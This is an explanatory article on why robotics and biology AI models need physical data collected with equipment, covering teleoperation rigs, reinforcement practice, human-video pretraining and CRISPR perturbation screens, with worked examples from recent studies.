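# Physical data for robotics and biology: why AI needs equipment to collect it, and who will supply that equipment

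## What physical data are and why they cannot be scraped from the web

Physical data are AI training data that someone has to produce by measuring the physical world with equipment. Examples include measurements of the path of a robot's arm, the pressure on its fingertips, and the molecules inside a living cell. By contrast, people made the text and images on the web for their own reasons, and AI developers copied them afterwards. Robotics needs physical data to train robot policies, which are models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Biology needs them for virtual cell models, which predict how a cell will respond to a drug or a disabled gene. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the world held around 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of good, accessible text. In *How to Train Your Robot*, Potter (2026) finds no public stock of robot data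 of comparable size.

### A passage of text, a robot demonstration and a cell

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text. For the sentence "The kettle boils when the water reaches a hundred degrees," the training program gives the model "The kettle" and compares its prediction with "boils". It then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error, and repeats the process with "The kettle boils". The ten-word sentence provides nine examples this way, and nobody has to label them because the text already contains each correct answer.

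A robot policy also learns from examples with known answers, but somebody has to make them. The most common method has been teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task while its sensors record a "demonstration". In *DROID* (2024), a large public collection, each demonstration includes video from three stereo cameras, the positions and velocities of seven arm joints, and the opening of the gripper, all recorded fifteen times a second, along with a short written instruction. Some newer demonstrations also record touch, and those in *CoTacWAM* (2026) include tactile measurements from both gripper pads.

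A single robot demonstration yields more training examples than a paragraph of text. *MolmoAct2* (2026) uses a filtered version of DROID with 74,604 demonstrations and 17,758,044 frames, which is about 238 time steps, or roughly sixteen seconds of motion, per demonstration. But recording each one took a robot, an operator and a scene that somebody had set up.

Each time step also needs an action label, which records the movement the operator commanded at that moment. The robot's actual movement can differ from the command, as Zhao, Kumar and colleagues explain in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023). In their system, ALOHA, an operator moves two small "leader" arms by hand and two larger "follower" arms copy them, while four webcams film and the computer takes fifty readings a second. The system records the follower's joint positions as the robot's observation.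 It records the leader's positions as the action, because the gap between the two determines how hard the follower's motors push.

The standard way to learn from such a record is behavioural cloning, an idea that Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues (2026), in *LeRobot*, trace to work by Dean Pomerleau in 1988. The model sees what the robot observed at one step, predicts the action, and receives a correction in proportion to how far its prediction lies from the label. Suppose a gripper is closing on a wooden block 44 mm wide. With invented numbers, four steps might look like this:

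| Step | Measured opening (mm) | Action label: commanded opening (mm) | Model's prediction (mm) | Error (mm) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 52 | 50 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | 52 | 44 | 45 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 44 | 38 | 44 | +6 | 36 |
| 4 | 44 | 36 | 43 | +7 | 49 |

A simple measure of the model's error is the average of (â − a)² over all steps, where a is the label and â the prediction. Here it is 90 ÷ 4 = 22.5. Training changes the parameters to lower that average. Most of the error comes from the last two rows, where the block has stopped the fingers at 44 mm but the operator keeps closing the controls to 38 and then 36, so the motor presses towards a position it cannot reach. The model has learned where the fingers go but not yet how to squeeze. A real policy predicts many numbers at once, in ALOHA's case six joints and a gripper for each of two arms.

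Often several different movements would work, but averaging them can produce one that doesn't. For example, a robot could pass a bottle on the left or the right, but the average of those two paths runs into the bottle. Many recent policies therefore learn a distribution over whole sequences of movement, as *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes.

A harder problem is that a robot's actions change what it sees next. If the policy grips too weakly, the block slips, and the next camera frame shows a block lying at an angle that no demonstration contains. The policy's next action is then unreliable, and its errors accumulate. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats this mismatch, called covariate shift, as a primary obstacle to trusting cloned policies. Zhao and colleagues reduced it by having their model predict a sequence of actions at a time. With only about 50 demonstrations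 per task, or roughly ten minutes of data, their robot slotted in a battery and opened a condiment cup with success rates of 80 to 90%. But Cadene and colleagues note that a single-task model of this type needs retraining whenever the conditions change, so the need for data comes from the variety of kitchens, objects and tasks that a general robot would meet.

The equivalent data in biology come from a wet lab, where people or machines handle and measure cells, proteins or chemicals. In a method called Perturb-seq, researchers make a deliberate change, or perturbation, to each cell by using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn down one gene. About a week later, they sequence the cell's RNA, the working copies it makes of the genes it is using, along with a tag that identifies the gene they turned down. This gives them a count for each gene, which they compare with the count from untreated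 cells. Suppose untreated cells average 40 RNA copies of gene A, 25 of gene B and 10 of gene C, while cells with gene A turned down average 6, 25 and 19. Gene A has dropped by 85%, as intended, B is unchanged, and C has nearly doubled. A virtual cell model has to predict the changes in B and C from the untreated counts and the name of the perturbed gene.

One such list is a poor measurement. Sequencing destroys the cell, as *PerturbDiff* (2026) points out, so researchers can't observe the same cell before and after a perturbation and have to compare different cells. *Beyond Representation* (Bunne and Regev, 2026) adds that the common droplet-based technique captures only 5 to 20% of each cell's RNA copies. Researchers make up for both problems by measuring many cells. Replogle, Saunders and colleagues kept more than 2.5 million, with a median of over 100 per perturbation (*Mapping information-rich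 genotype-phenotype landscapes with genome-scale Perturb-seq*, 2022). In their leukaemia cells, 2,987 of 9,608 perturbations (31%) detectably changed gene activity, compared with 2% of the controls.

| | Passage of text | Robot demonstration | Cell measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | The words so far | Camera frames, joint positions, an instruction | Gene counts of untreated cells and the name of the perturbed gene |
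| What it predicts | The next word | The commanded movement | Gene counts after the perturbation |
| Who supplies the right answer | The writer | A person steering a robot | An experimenter in a wet lab |
| What one recording gives | An example for nearly every word | An example for every time step, about 238 in filtered DROID | One noisy list, useful only beside many others |

### Observing and intervening

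Action labels and perturbations both record what someone did to the world and what happened afterwards, whereas most data on the web record only what happened.

Several causes can produce the same pattern in data. If genes A and C always rise together in thousands of untouched cells, A may switch on C, C may switch on A, or some stress on the cell may raise both. Measuring a million more untouched cells would confirm the pattern but not show which explanation is right. Turning A down and measuring C would at least show whether A drives C.

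*The Causal Description Gap (2026)* states this mathematically, building on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between observing a system and intervening in it. For the family of systems it studies, even unlimited observation leaves out information about interventions, and the missing amount grows with the square of the system's size. This is a worst-case result about systems chosen to show the gap, so it does not establish how much a model of real cells could infer from observation. In practice, models seem able to infer some of the effects of interventions. Bunne and Regev report that models trained on large collections of unperturbed cells, then adjusted on perturbed ones, have predicted the effects of new perturbations with partial success.

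Video has the same weakness. McCarthy, Tan and colleagues (2024) observe in *Towards Generalist Robot Learning from Internet Video* that unlabeled footage does not show which changes were caused by the person and which had other causes.

Besides observations, the web contains many reports of experiments and repairs, and a language model trained on them can answer many questions about cause and effect. But the web cannot provide the results of interventions that nobody has made, or that somebody made and never wrote up.

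### What the web does hold

Cooking videos are the obvious objection to the claim that physical data cannot be scraped from the web. They show people cracking eggs, draining pasta and prising open jars, and millions of new videos go online every day. Video does capture a good deal of cooking. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists what footage from cameras worn by people offers a robot: the order of the steps, the changes in the objects, and the positions of hands and objects relative to each other.

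McCarthy and colleagues say that the video lacks motor commands, forces, touch and the sense of body position, and that robot labels generally cannot be added afterwards because the person on screen is not moving a robot's joints. Most web video also comes from a single ordinary camera and so contains no true measurement of depth, according to *Efficient Sensorimotor Learning for Open-world Robot Manipulation* (2025). In the wooden block example, the fingers stay at 44 mm in steps 3 and 4 while the command changes from 38 to 36, so the two moments could look identical on film.

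Researchers can recover some of this information from video. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025) surveys methods that infer the likely action from the change between frames. Other methods reconstruct the hand in three dimensions and translate its path into robot motion, though Wang and colleagues warn that hidden fingers and ambiguous depth can corrupt the resulting labels. *Robot Learning with Visual Predicted Force* (2026) estimates force from the visible bending of the gripper under load. This would be much harder with a steel spoon pressed against a pan, because the spoon bends less visibly. Groups that want measured force still build instruments for it. *TacClip* (2026) presents a sensor that clips on without covering the fingerpads, and *FACT* (2026) draws on 2,000 hours of human handwork recorded with calibrated touch sensors to fill a gap in existing data.

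Robot recordings are also online. By September 2025, more than 2,200 contributors had shared over 16,000 datasets in the format that Cadene and colleagues maintain, and anyone can download them. These are still physical data, because someone had to record each dataset with a robot, and downloading them again adds no new data.

Published papers describe biological interventions, but they often leave out the details needed to repeat them and the data needed to measure their effects. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. None of the papers described its experiments fully enough to repeat them without asking the original researchers. The data needed to calculate the size of the effect were public for only 4 of the 193 experiments, and for 68% the team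 could not get them even on request. Researchers also tend to publish what worked, so failed perturbations, which are just as necessary for training a model, often go unreported. The papers dated from 2010 to 2012, and the team excluded those reporting only genomics or other high-throughput work, so the finding applies more to ordinary bench experiments than to work such as gene counts, where the data are the main product.

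Public databases of gene counts are the strongest counterexample. One of them, PerturBase, gathers 122 perturbation datasets from 46 studies (*VCWorld*, 2025), so a developer can scrape data from real interventions, but coverage is limited. *A genome-scale single-cell CRISPRi map of trans gene regulation* describes earlier maps as restricted by the perturbations researchers tried and the cell lines they used. Results also do not carry over well from one kind of cell to another. Replogle and colleagues found that responses to the same perturbations had a typical correlation of 0.50 between two time points in leukaemia cells, but 0.23 between leukaemia and retinal cells.

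Testing genes in combination is even less feasible. *Genome-scale mapping of variant, enhancer and gene function* reports a screen of human immune cells that targeted 7,664 genes one at a time, with a median of 402 usable cells per gene. Those genes form about 29 million pairs, and testing every pair as thoroughly in just one cell type would take nearly 12 billion cells. Two million cells passed the screen's quality checks. Large perturbation atlases, which are datasets that span many perturbations, provide more data but still come nowhere near 12 billion cells.

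### Where the data enter training, and what people dispute

Developers train large models in stages. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, a language model learns to predict the next token in huge amounts of text. Later stages, called post-training, fit the model to a use, for instance with a smaller set of carefully chosen examples or with rewards based on people's judgements. Developers can add physical data during pretraining or post-training. McCarthy and colleagues describe some groups that adapt a model pretrained on web data using robot recordings, and others that mix web data and robot recordings from the start. In biology, *PerturbDiff* pretrains on perturbed and unperturbed cells together because perturbed ones are scarce.

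Researchers disagree about how much physical data AI models need. If models can learn most of what they need from pretraining on web data, a modest amount of measurement might be enough to teach them the rest. Otherwise, someone has to record the physical world on a far larger scale. Researchers also disagree about whether the new data should come from robots at work, from people wearing cameras or, for biology, from laboratories that measure cells in bulk. There is a separate dispute over whether AI developers will own the robots, sensors and wet labs that produce the data or rely on outside firms and shared facilities.

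## The case for recording robots at work

Many roboticists think the best training data for a robot come from the robot itself. When an operator steers the robot that will do the job, the recording contains only movements its joints can make and forces its gripper met. Potter considers this match the major benefit of teleoperation. A human hand can twist and squeeze in ways that a two-fingered gripper cannot copy. Recordings from the target robot avoid this mismatch, which roboticists call the embodiment gap.

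The robotics company Physical Intelligence has argued for this view in a series of papers and posts. Its *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) points out that nobody posts instructions online for moving an arm across a greasy pan, because readers already know how and writers could not put it into words. The company compares learning to act without recordings of physical behaviour to learning to see without images. It wants recordings varied enough that each new task needs only a little more data, rather than recordings of every task a robot might do.

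### How an operator teaches a robot

A teleoperation session starts with a scene, such as a T-shirt crumpled in a basket. The operator moves a control device, and a computer converts the device's position into a command for the robot's joints many times a second. The computer stores each command with the camera images and joint positions recorded at the same moment. Then somebody crumples the shirt again and the operator starts over. One operator can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026).

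The rigs differ mainly in how they turn the operator's movement into the robot's. Operators find leader and follower arms like ALOHA's intuitive because each joint of the robot copies the matching joint of the leader arm. *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (Yan, Gongye and colleagues, 2026) describes two drawbacks. A leader arm can control only a robot with the same structure, so a robot with a different structure needs a new leader arm. The ratio between the operator's movement and the robot's is also fixed, which makes delicate work hard.

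Virtual-reality headsets with hand controllers work with almost any arm. The computer usually tracks changes in the controller's position, so moving it five centimetres to the left shifts the gripper to the left from wherever it is. The operator therefore has no fixed reference point, and Yan and colleagues report that the resulting demonstrations are jerkier and more variable, and so harder for a model to learn from. Exoskeletons, which the operator wears, can also steer a robot of a different shape. The computer finds the position and direction of the wearer's hand, then solves for joint angles that put the gripper in the same pose. The existing designs that Yan and colleagues discuss send movement only from the person to the robot. If the robot has been working on its own, the exoskeleton does not move to match it, so taking over halfway through a task is awkward.

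All these rigs can record commands, joint positions and images. They usually miss what the fingertips touched, and the operator usually can't feel it either. Yan and colleagues built a small tabletop arm that addresses part of the problem by pushing back against the operator's hand when the robot meets resistance, though it does not resist twisting. It also lets the operator change the scale. The gripper's position x_f follows the hand's position x_l by the rule

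x_f = α(x_l − c_l) + c_t

where c_l and c_t are the centres of the two workspaces. At α = 2, which the team used for carrying objects, a 10 mm hand movement moves the gripper 20 mm. At α = 0.5, for inserting them, it moves the gripper 5 mm.

No single laboratory could record enough variety this way, so researchers began to pool their recordings. RoboNet combined data from several kinds of robot, and in 2023 the Open X-Embodiment project merged datasets from many sources. Researchers used the merged data to train the RT-X models and later Octo. *The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) credits this work with showing that skills can transfer between tasks and between robots. Physical Intelligence also pretrains on many different robots and relies on the target robot for the last stages of training. This is less strict than the argument about matching bodies suggests.

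### Clumsy operators and wasted recordings

The most common complaint about teleoperation is about the quality of the demonstrations. Nikita Rudin (2026), in *How to avoid the teleoperation trap in robotics development*, argues that operators who can't feel what they touch or judge depth reliably will move slowly and overcorrect, and that the robot will learn to do the same. Potter believes that only a fraction of teleoperation data is useful for training, though he gives no figure.

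Rudin also objects that teleoperation datasets are too small. They are more than 100,000 times smaller than those behind language and vision models, and they grow only as fast as people can record them. He thinks every moved shelf or unfamiliar door handle requires another demonstration. Rudin runs Flexion, a company that trains robots in simulation, so he has a commercial interest in the alternative. He is right that recording takes a lot of labour, but he overstates how often variation requires new demonstrations. A Physical Intelligence robot has folded clothes it had not seen before, in a home that was new to it, for over two hours without interruption.

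That robot had learned partly from its own attempts, which is how the company tries to get past the limits of its operators.

### Practice and correction

A policy that only copies demonstrations can at best match them. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) therefore start with a policy trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, adjust it to one task, and have the robot attempt that task repeatedly. An operator watches some of the attempts and takes over when the robot makes a mistake. People then label each attempt as a success or a failure.

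The label applies to a whole attempt, which may last several minutes, so the team needs a way to work out which movements helped. This is a problem for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its actions. The team trains a second model, called a value function, to estimate how many time steps remain until the task succeeds. Each step costs one point, so a situation with 400 steps left has a value of −400, and a failure carries a large extra penalty. The advantage of an action measures whether things went better than the value function expected:

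A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(afterwards) − V(now)

Suppose a robot is folding a shirt and the estimate is that it needs 400 more steps. Fifty steps later, it has flattened a sleeve and the estimate has dropped to 320. The advantage is −50 − 320 + 400 = 30, so the robot is 30 steps ahead of expectations. If it had dropped the sleeve and the estimate had risen to 420, the advantage would have been −50 − 420 + 400 = −70.

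The policy then trains on all the recordings, with a label that marks each action as good or bad depending on whether its advantage passes a threshold. The team marks every human correction as good. When the robot is working, the team sets the label to "good", and the policy produces the kind of action that had that label in training. This lets the policy learn from failed attempts, whereas plain imitation would copy the mistakes.

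Amin and colleagues tested the method on laundry, cardboard boxes and espresso. Compared with the same model before practice, the number of successes per hour more than doubled for espresso and for a varied pile of laundry, and the failure rate fell by about half. Success rates passed 90% on everything except the varied laundry, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. The amount of practice was modest:

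| Task | Attempts in each of two rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300, with no corrections | 50% more successes per hour |
| Assembling boxes | 600 alone, 360 with corrections | Twice as many successes per hour, after a drop in the first round |
| Folding one T-shirt with its collar facing up | 600, with no corrections | 97% success |

The company ran these tests on its own model, but they do counter another of Rudin's arguments, that trial and error on real robots would take years and millions of attempts, and would wear out the hardware. That may be true for a robot starting from nothing, but this one had already learned roughly how to fold a shirt.

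Robots still need people's help to practise. In the π∗0.6 experiments, people labelled the outcomes, reset the scenes and stepped in with corrections. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, lists slow trials, costly resets, wear and safety risks among the drawbacks of practising on real machines. Amin and colleagues found that human corrections are good for fixing large mistakes but unlikely to improve subtler things such as speed, because taking control interrupts the robot and even experts do it inconsistently.

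Having an operator take over when a robot fails can save recording time. Yan and colleagues keep only the clip after the takeover, so the new data come from situations where the policy fails. Policies trained with these clips did better than those trained on the same number of ordinary demonstrations. In HIL-SERL, another method that *Physical AI* describes, people help less as the robot improves.

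Practising every task on every object would be expensive, but early results from the company Humanoid suggest this may be unnecessary. In *KinetIQ Ascend*, a robot that practised picking up a single object also got better at picking up objects it had never practised on. Humanoid wants 99.9% success at human speed or faster, because a robot on a production line may repeat the same action thousands of times a day.

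Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence expects robots doing paid work to supply much of this experience eventually. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described a "flywheel" in which robots that are useful enough to deploy collect experience on the job, which makes them better and so more useful. Starting with a narrower job would let the process begin sooner. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened a test version of a service that lets customers upload data and adapt its models to their own robots.

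### The argument from touch

Some roboticists think that robots will never become dexterous by learning from cameras alone, because dexterity depends on forces that cameras do not record. The best-known version of this argument comes from Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he predicted that the current approach to training humanoid robots would fail despite the billions of dollars invested in it.

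Brooks argues that machine learning succeeded in speech recognition, image recognition and language models with data that engineers had first prepared. For speech, they divided the raw sound into frequency bands before a model learned from it. That technique came from telephone networks, where engineers had already worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Touch has no equivalent, because people have never developed a technology to capture it, store it and play it back. Brooks therefore thinks that companies such as Figure and Tesla are collecting the wrong data by turning to video of people at work.

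Two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University show how much hands depend on touch. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long. The hairless skin of a hand has around 17,000 receptors for light touch, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip.

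The match experiment is good evidence that touch makes people faster and surer. But the woman did light the match, and she could still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand. She had also spent her life relying on her fingertips. A robot that never had a sense of touch might learn to use other signals instead.

Brooks's argument also counts against much of today's teleoperation. He calls the touch data from such rigs very crude and quotes his colleague Benjie Holson's list of their weaknesses: no force feedback at the wrist, little control of individual fingers, no sense of touch, and precision of perhaps one to three centimetres. Brooks is more hopeful about a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT that fixes a robot hand to a glove, about ten centimetres from the operator's hand. The robot hand has touch sensors in its fingers and palm, and the operator feels resistance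 at the joints.

The essay caused an uproar among roboticists, according to a profile of Brooks in the Deccan Herald, and the researcher Chris Paxton was among those who disagreed. The most damaging evidence against it came when Physical Intelligence tried fifteen household challenges that Holson had proposed for humanoid robots. He had chosen some of them because he thought they would need a sense of force. Within months of his proposal, the company had completed eleven, including using a key and spreading peanut butter, with cameras and simple grippers. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson says he "wildly underestimated" what such robots could do. His explanation is that a camera near the fingers can detect force indirectly, because the rubber fingertips bend and the knife crushes the bread.

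Most tasks took under nine hours of new data each, and the policies succeeded 52% of the time on average. Physical Intelligence also trained a general-purpose model on the same new data without the earlier robot training, and that model failed at every task. The result weakens the argument from touch but supports recording robots, since operators had steered robots through each task hundreds of times.

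Those recordings may also have contained some information about force, in the gap between commanded and measured positions, as ALOHA's do.

Brooks's claim that robots can't learn dexterous tasks without touch data now looks doubtful, though touch might still make them more reliable or reduce the amount of data they need. Holson himself warns that a different table, different lighting or another sock might make the robot fail, and he estimates that each step towards generality takes about ten times as much data.

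### How tolerance drives up the data

Xu, Xu and colleagues measured how the number of demonstrations a robot needs grows as a task demands more precision. They trained over 100 policies in a simulator on three tasks. In the first, a robot arm put a square peg into a hole with a clearance of 4 to 10 mm. In the second, it stacked slender blocks whose bases had half-widths of 4 to 10 mm. In the third, it rolled a ball through a distant circle with a radius of 35 to 200 mm.

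Software produced all the demonstrations, without human operators. For the peg and the blocks, the team used scripts that knew the exact position of every object. The ball was too hard to script, so they used a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The policies then learned by imitating only the successful demonstrations.

At any given tolerance, the failure rate followed a power law:

log₂(1 − S) = a · log₂(N) + b

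Here S is the success rate, N is the number of demonstrations, and a and b are fitted numbers. For the peg with 10 mm of clearance, a was −0.72, so doubling the demonstrations cut failures by about 39%. With 4 mm of clearance, a was −0.19, so doubling the demonstrations cut failures by only 12%. Halving the failure rate would take 2.6 times as much data with 10 mm of clearance and about 38 times as much with 4 mm.

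The team then fixed the success rate and asked how N depends on the tolerance P:

log₂(N) = m / (P − c) + n

The number c is the finest tolerance the whole system can reach. As P approaches c, the fraction grows without limit, and N grows much faster still because the fraction is an exponent. For a 70% success rate on the peg task, the fitted values were m = 14.95, n = 7.55 and c = 2.35 mm. At 10 mm of clearance, 14.95 ÷ 7.65 + 7.55 = 9.50, and 2 to the power of 9.50 is about 730 demonstrations. Smaller clearances give:

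| Clearance (mm) | log₂(N) | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.50 | about 730 |
| 7 | 10.77 | about 1,700 |
| 5 | 13.19 | about 9,400 |
| 4 | 16.61 | about 100,000 |

If each demonstration takes half a minute, going from 10 mm to 4 mm would raise the recording time from six hours to more than 800 hours.

The team estimated the largest numbers by extrapolating the fitted power laws from smaller datasets. The sizes that the paper gives as examples run from 200 to 2,000. The team also chose c to make the second formula fit as well as possible, using only five or six tolerances per task, so the close fit is weaker evidence than it looks. The steep rise is probably real, at least for these simulated tasks, but the exact figure of 100,000 is unreliable.

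Better recordings helped more than additional ones. Without the wrist camera, the limit c for the peg rose from 2.35 to 3.85 mm. Changing the style of demonstration lowered the limit. The original script paused at the hole to make two small corrections and succeeded about 98% of the time at 5 mm. A bolder script pushed the peg straight in and succeeded only about half the time, but policies trained on its successes reached a limit of 1.27 mm. Xu, Xu and colleagues think the corrections hurt training because they paired similar images with different movements. This supports Rudin's complaint about operators who hesitate and overcorrect, and suggests discarding the hesitant demonstrations. None of the systems had a touch sensor, so the experiment didn't measure how far touch would lower the limit.

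Robots can also become more precise through practice. In March 2026, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues described a method in *RL Token* for the last millimetre of a task, where Physical Intelligence's policies tend to slow down or miss. They freeze the large policy and train a small network to adjust its movements, using a compressed summary of the large policy's computations. The small network has little to learn, so a few hours of practice or less is enough. The team tested the method on real robots with screws, zip ties, chargers and Ethernet plugs. The robots did the hardest part of each task up to three times faster than before, and in one task they did that part faster than expert teleoperators. The success rate for inserting a screw rose from 20% to 65%. That is a large gain for so little data, but a 65% success rate is still far too low for a factory.

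## The case for recording people instead of robots

People already do most of the tasks that robots might learn, without needing a robot, a control rig or anyone to reset the scene. Some developers therefore want to record people at work with cameras, gloves or handheld grippers, and collect only a small final share of the data with robots. The robotics company Generalist reports that its model GEN-1, announced in April 2026, first learned from half a million hours of human activity and then needed about one hour of robot data per task.

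The RAI Institute, a robotics research organisation, points out that people are also quicker and more skilful with their own hands than when using a teleoperation rig. The drawback of recording people is that their hands differ from the robot's, a problem known as the embodiment gap.

### Cameras, gloves and grippers

First-person video is the easiest recording to make. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) describes a camera that weighs under 45 grams and attaches magnetically to a mount on the head, chest or wrist. Buyers ask for wrist footage because a head camera can miss the moment a hand touches an object. Small objects are the hardest to film, according to the RAI Institute, because the hand holding them hides them. Gloves with sensors can track the fingers when they are out of the camera's view.

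A handheld gripper avoids the problem of fingers because the person has to do the task with the same two-fingered tool as the robot. The device is a copy of the robot's gripper that a person squeezes by hand. *Universal Manipulation Interface* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used one to collect demonstrations in many places without taking a robot there. According to The Robot Report, Generalist grew out of that work.

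Software still has to work out where the gripper was at each moment. In *Imitation Learning with Precisely Labeled Human Demonstrations*, Song (2025) makes this easier by giving the gripper a colour that nothing else in the scene has. A program finds the coloured region and fits the gripper's known shape to it to get the gripper's position and angle. The method depends on the experimenter choosing how the gripper looks, so it doesn't work on footage of bare hands.

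### Turning a hand into robot data

*EgoScale*, by Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) at the chip company Nvidia and two universities, is the largest published test of training robots on video of people's bare hands. Its method turns the video into action labels in three steps.

The first step is tracking, in which one program estimates the path of the camera on the person's head and another marks 21 points on each hand in every frame. These estimates are noisy.

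The second step is to find out how the wrist moved through the room, since the camera was moving too. Suppose the wrist is 40 cm in front of the camera and then 45 cm, while the head has moved forward by 5 cm. The wrist has really moved 10 cm. In three dimensions, with rotation included, the calculation is

W = T · H

where H is the position and angle of the wrist relative to the camera, T is the position and angle of the camera in the room, and W is the result for the wrist in the room. The action label is the change in W since the start of a short sequence of movement. A robot can follow the same wrist path even if its elbow bends differently, but only within its reach. The Unitree G1, a humanoid that the team also tested, has a shorter arm than the main robot and so can't reach as far.

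In the third step, a program converts the 21 points into angles for the 22 joints of a robot hand. It looks for angles that reproduce the human pose without bending any joint past its limit. The team tried two simpler methods, and both did worse. When the labels included only the wrist, robots gripped tools too weakly or closed their hands too early. Labels for the wrist and fingertips helped on some tasks, but small errors in a fingertip's position could produce implausible joint angles.

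In teleoperation data, the gap between commanded and measured position shows how hard the operator is pressing. Labels from recordings of people also lack this information. When a person holds the 44 mm wooden block from the earlier example, the label is 44 whether the grip is light or firm, so the model has to learn how hard to squeeze from robot data.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ropedia W0*, skip the third step. They draw the skeleton of the hand onto each image, using human bones for a person and robot joints for a robot, and train one model on both. The model predicts the next frames of video and does not control a robot directly, so the skeleton doesn't have to be converted into a robot command. They trained it on about 10,000 hours of human video and 3,000 hours of robot video. Checking the labels took a lot of work. The team compared each hand with the results of two other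 tracking programs and used a third to flag hands belonging to somebody else. In the robot recordings, skeletons calculated from the joint angles often missed the hand in the image, so people corrected them manually.

After pretraining on human video, a policy still has to learn to use a robot. The camera now shows a mechanical hand instead of a human one, and the policy also receives the robot's joint positions, which human recordings don't have. To bridge this gap, Zheng and colleagues added a training stage after pretraining and before post-training on demonstrations of the final task. For this stage, people and a teleoperated robot did the same 344 tabletop tasks, with matching cameras and the same gloves and wrist trackers. It used about 50 hours of human recordings and only 4 hours of robot recordings.

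### From 1,000 to 20,000 hours

The full EgoScale dataset has 20,854 hours of video from 9,869 scenes, including homes, flower shops and repair shops. Most of it has noisy labels, but 829 hours come from headsets that track hands accurately.

The main robot was a Galaxea R1 Pro with its base and torso fixed in place. It had two seven-joint arms and two hands with 22 joints each. The team gave it five tasks:

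- rolling up a T-shirt and putting it in a basket
- separating one card from a deck and sorting it by colour
- moving fruit with tongs
- unscrewing bottle caps
- drawing liquid from one tube with a syringe and injecting it into another

Post-training used 100 teleoperated demonstrations per task, except for the T-shirt, which had 20.

The team measured the effect of human data by pretraining separate models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of it. They skipped the bridging stage and gave every model the same post-training. Average task completion rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000. These scores give credit for partial success, so 0.71 doesn't mean 71% of attempts succeeded. For example, a robot that picks up a single card but never puts it in the holder scores 0.5.

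The team also measured how well each model predicted hand movements in human videos that it had not trained on. The error followed the formula

L = 0.024 − 0.003 · ln(D)

where D is the amount of human data. The paper gives D in hours, but the error would then turn negative above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for an average of squares. The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours:

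| Human data (hours) | Error from the formula |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0240 |
| 2,000 | 0.0219 |
| 4,000 | 0.0198 |
| 10,000 | 0.0171 |
| 20,000 | 0.0150 |

The fit is close (R² = 0.998), though it is based on only five data points. Models with lower error also did better on the robot, which is useful because developers can measure the error without running a robot.

In this range, each doubling of the hours of video lowers the error by about 0.002. The first doubling took 1,000 more hours and the last took 10,000, so each extra hour helps less than the one before. Zheng and colleagues see no diminishing returns here, which is true only if returns are measured per doubling.

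The team doesn't extrapolate beyond 20,000 hours. Under the formula, the error would reach zero at about 3 million hours, so the curve has to flatten before then. Task completion must flatten too, because it can't exceed 1. Developers may soon find out where the curves flatten. Memories.ai, the company behind the small camera that Shao describes, says its contributors recorded over a million hours in one month.

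The experiment tested only five tabletop tasks, each with demonstrations of that exact task, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the robot would work in an unfamiliar kitchen. It also didn't test what the same effort would have achieved if spent on recording more robot demonstrations, so it doesn't show which kind of recording is the better use of an hour.

### How much robot data is still needed

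Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) did make that comparison in *SuperSuit*, using a wheeled robot with two arms. The operator wears a 3.2 kg exoskeleton whose arm joints match the robot's one to one, so no program has to convert the arm movements. The operator can control the robot with the suit, or do the task in person while the suit records the same kind of commands.

In the largest test, the robot had to lift a crate, carry it and stack it. One policy, trained on 410 teleoperated demonstrations, succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts. Another, trained on 10 teleoperated demonstrations and 400 recorded without the robot, succeeded in 13 of 20.

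The operator could record 13.2 demonstrations an hour by teleoperation and 32.5 without the robot. The fully teleoperated set of 410 demonstrations would take 410 ÷ 13.2 = 31 hours. The mixed set, with 10 teleoperated demonstrations and 400 recorded without the robot, would take 10 ÷ 13.2 + 400 ÷ 32.5 = 13 hours, and the robot would be in use for less than one of them.

Twenty attempts are too few to show that the two policies are equally good. A policy that succeeds 13 times out of 20 could have a true success rate between about 43% and 82%. The study also used only one operator, who had about 1,000 hours of experience. The reported collection hours leave out setup and annotation. But the policy trained on the mixed set came within two successes of the one trained on teleoperated data at all four dataset sizes the team compared, from 60 to 410 demonstrations, so the saving in time looks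 real for this task.

Smaller datasets show how much depends on the ten robot demonstrations:

| Training data | Pick and place | Collecting blocks | Stacking crates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 with the robot | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Only recordings without the robot | 35% | 10% | 5% |
| 10 with the robot, 100 without | 85% | 60% | 40% |
| 110 with the robot | 85% | 65% | 40% |

Neither source worked well alone. Chen and colleagues don't know exactly why so few robot demonstrations help so much. Those ten are the only demonstrations that show the robot's arms, and the only ones in which its grippers touch anything.

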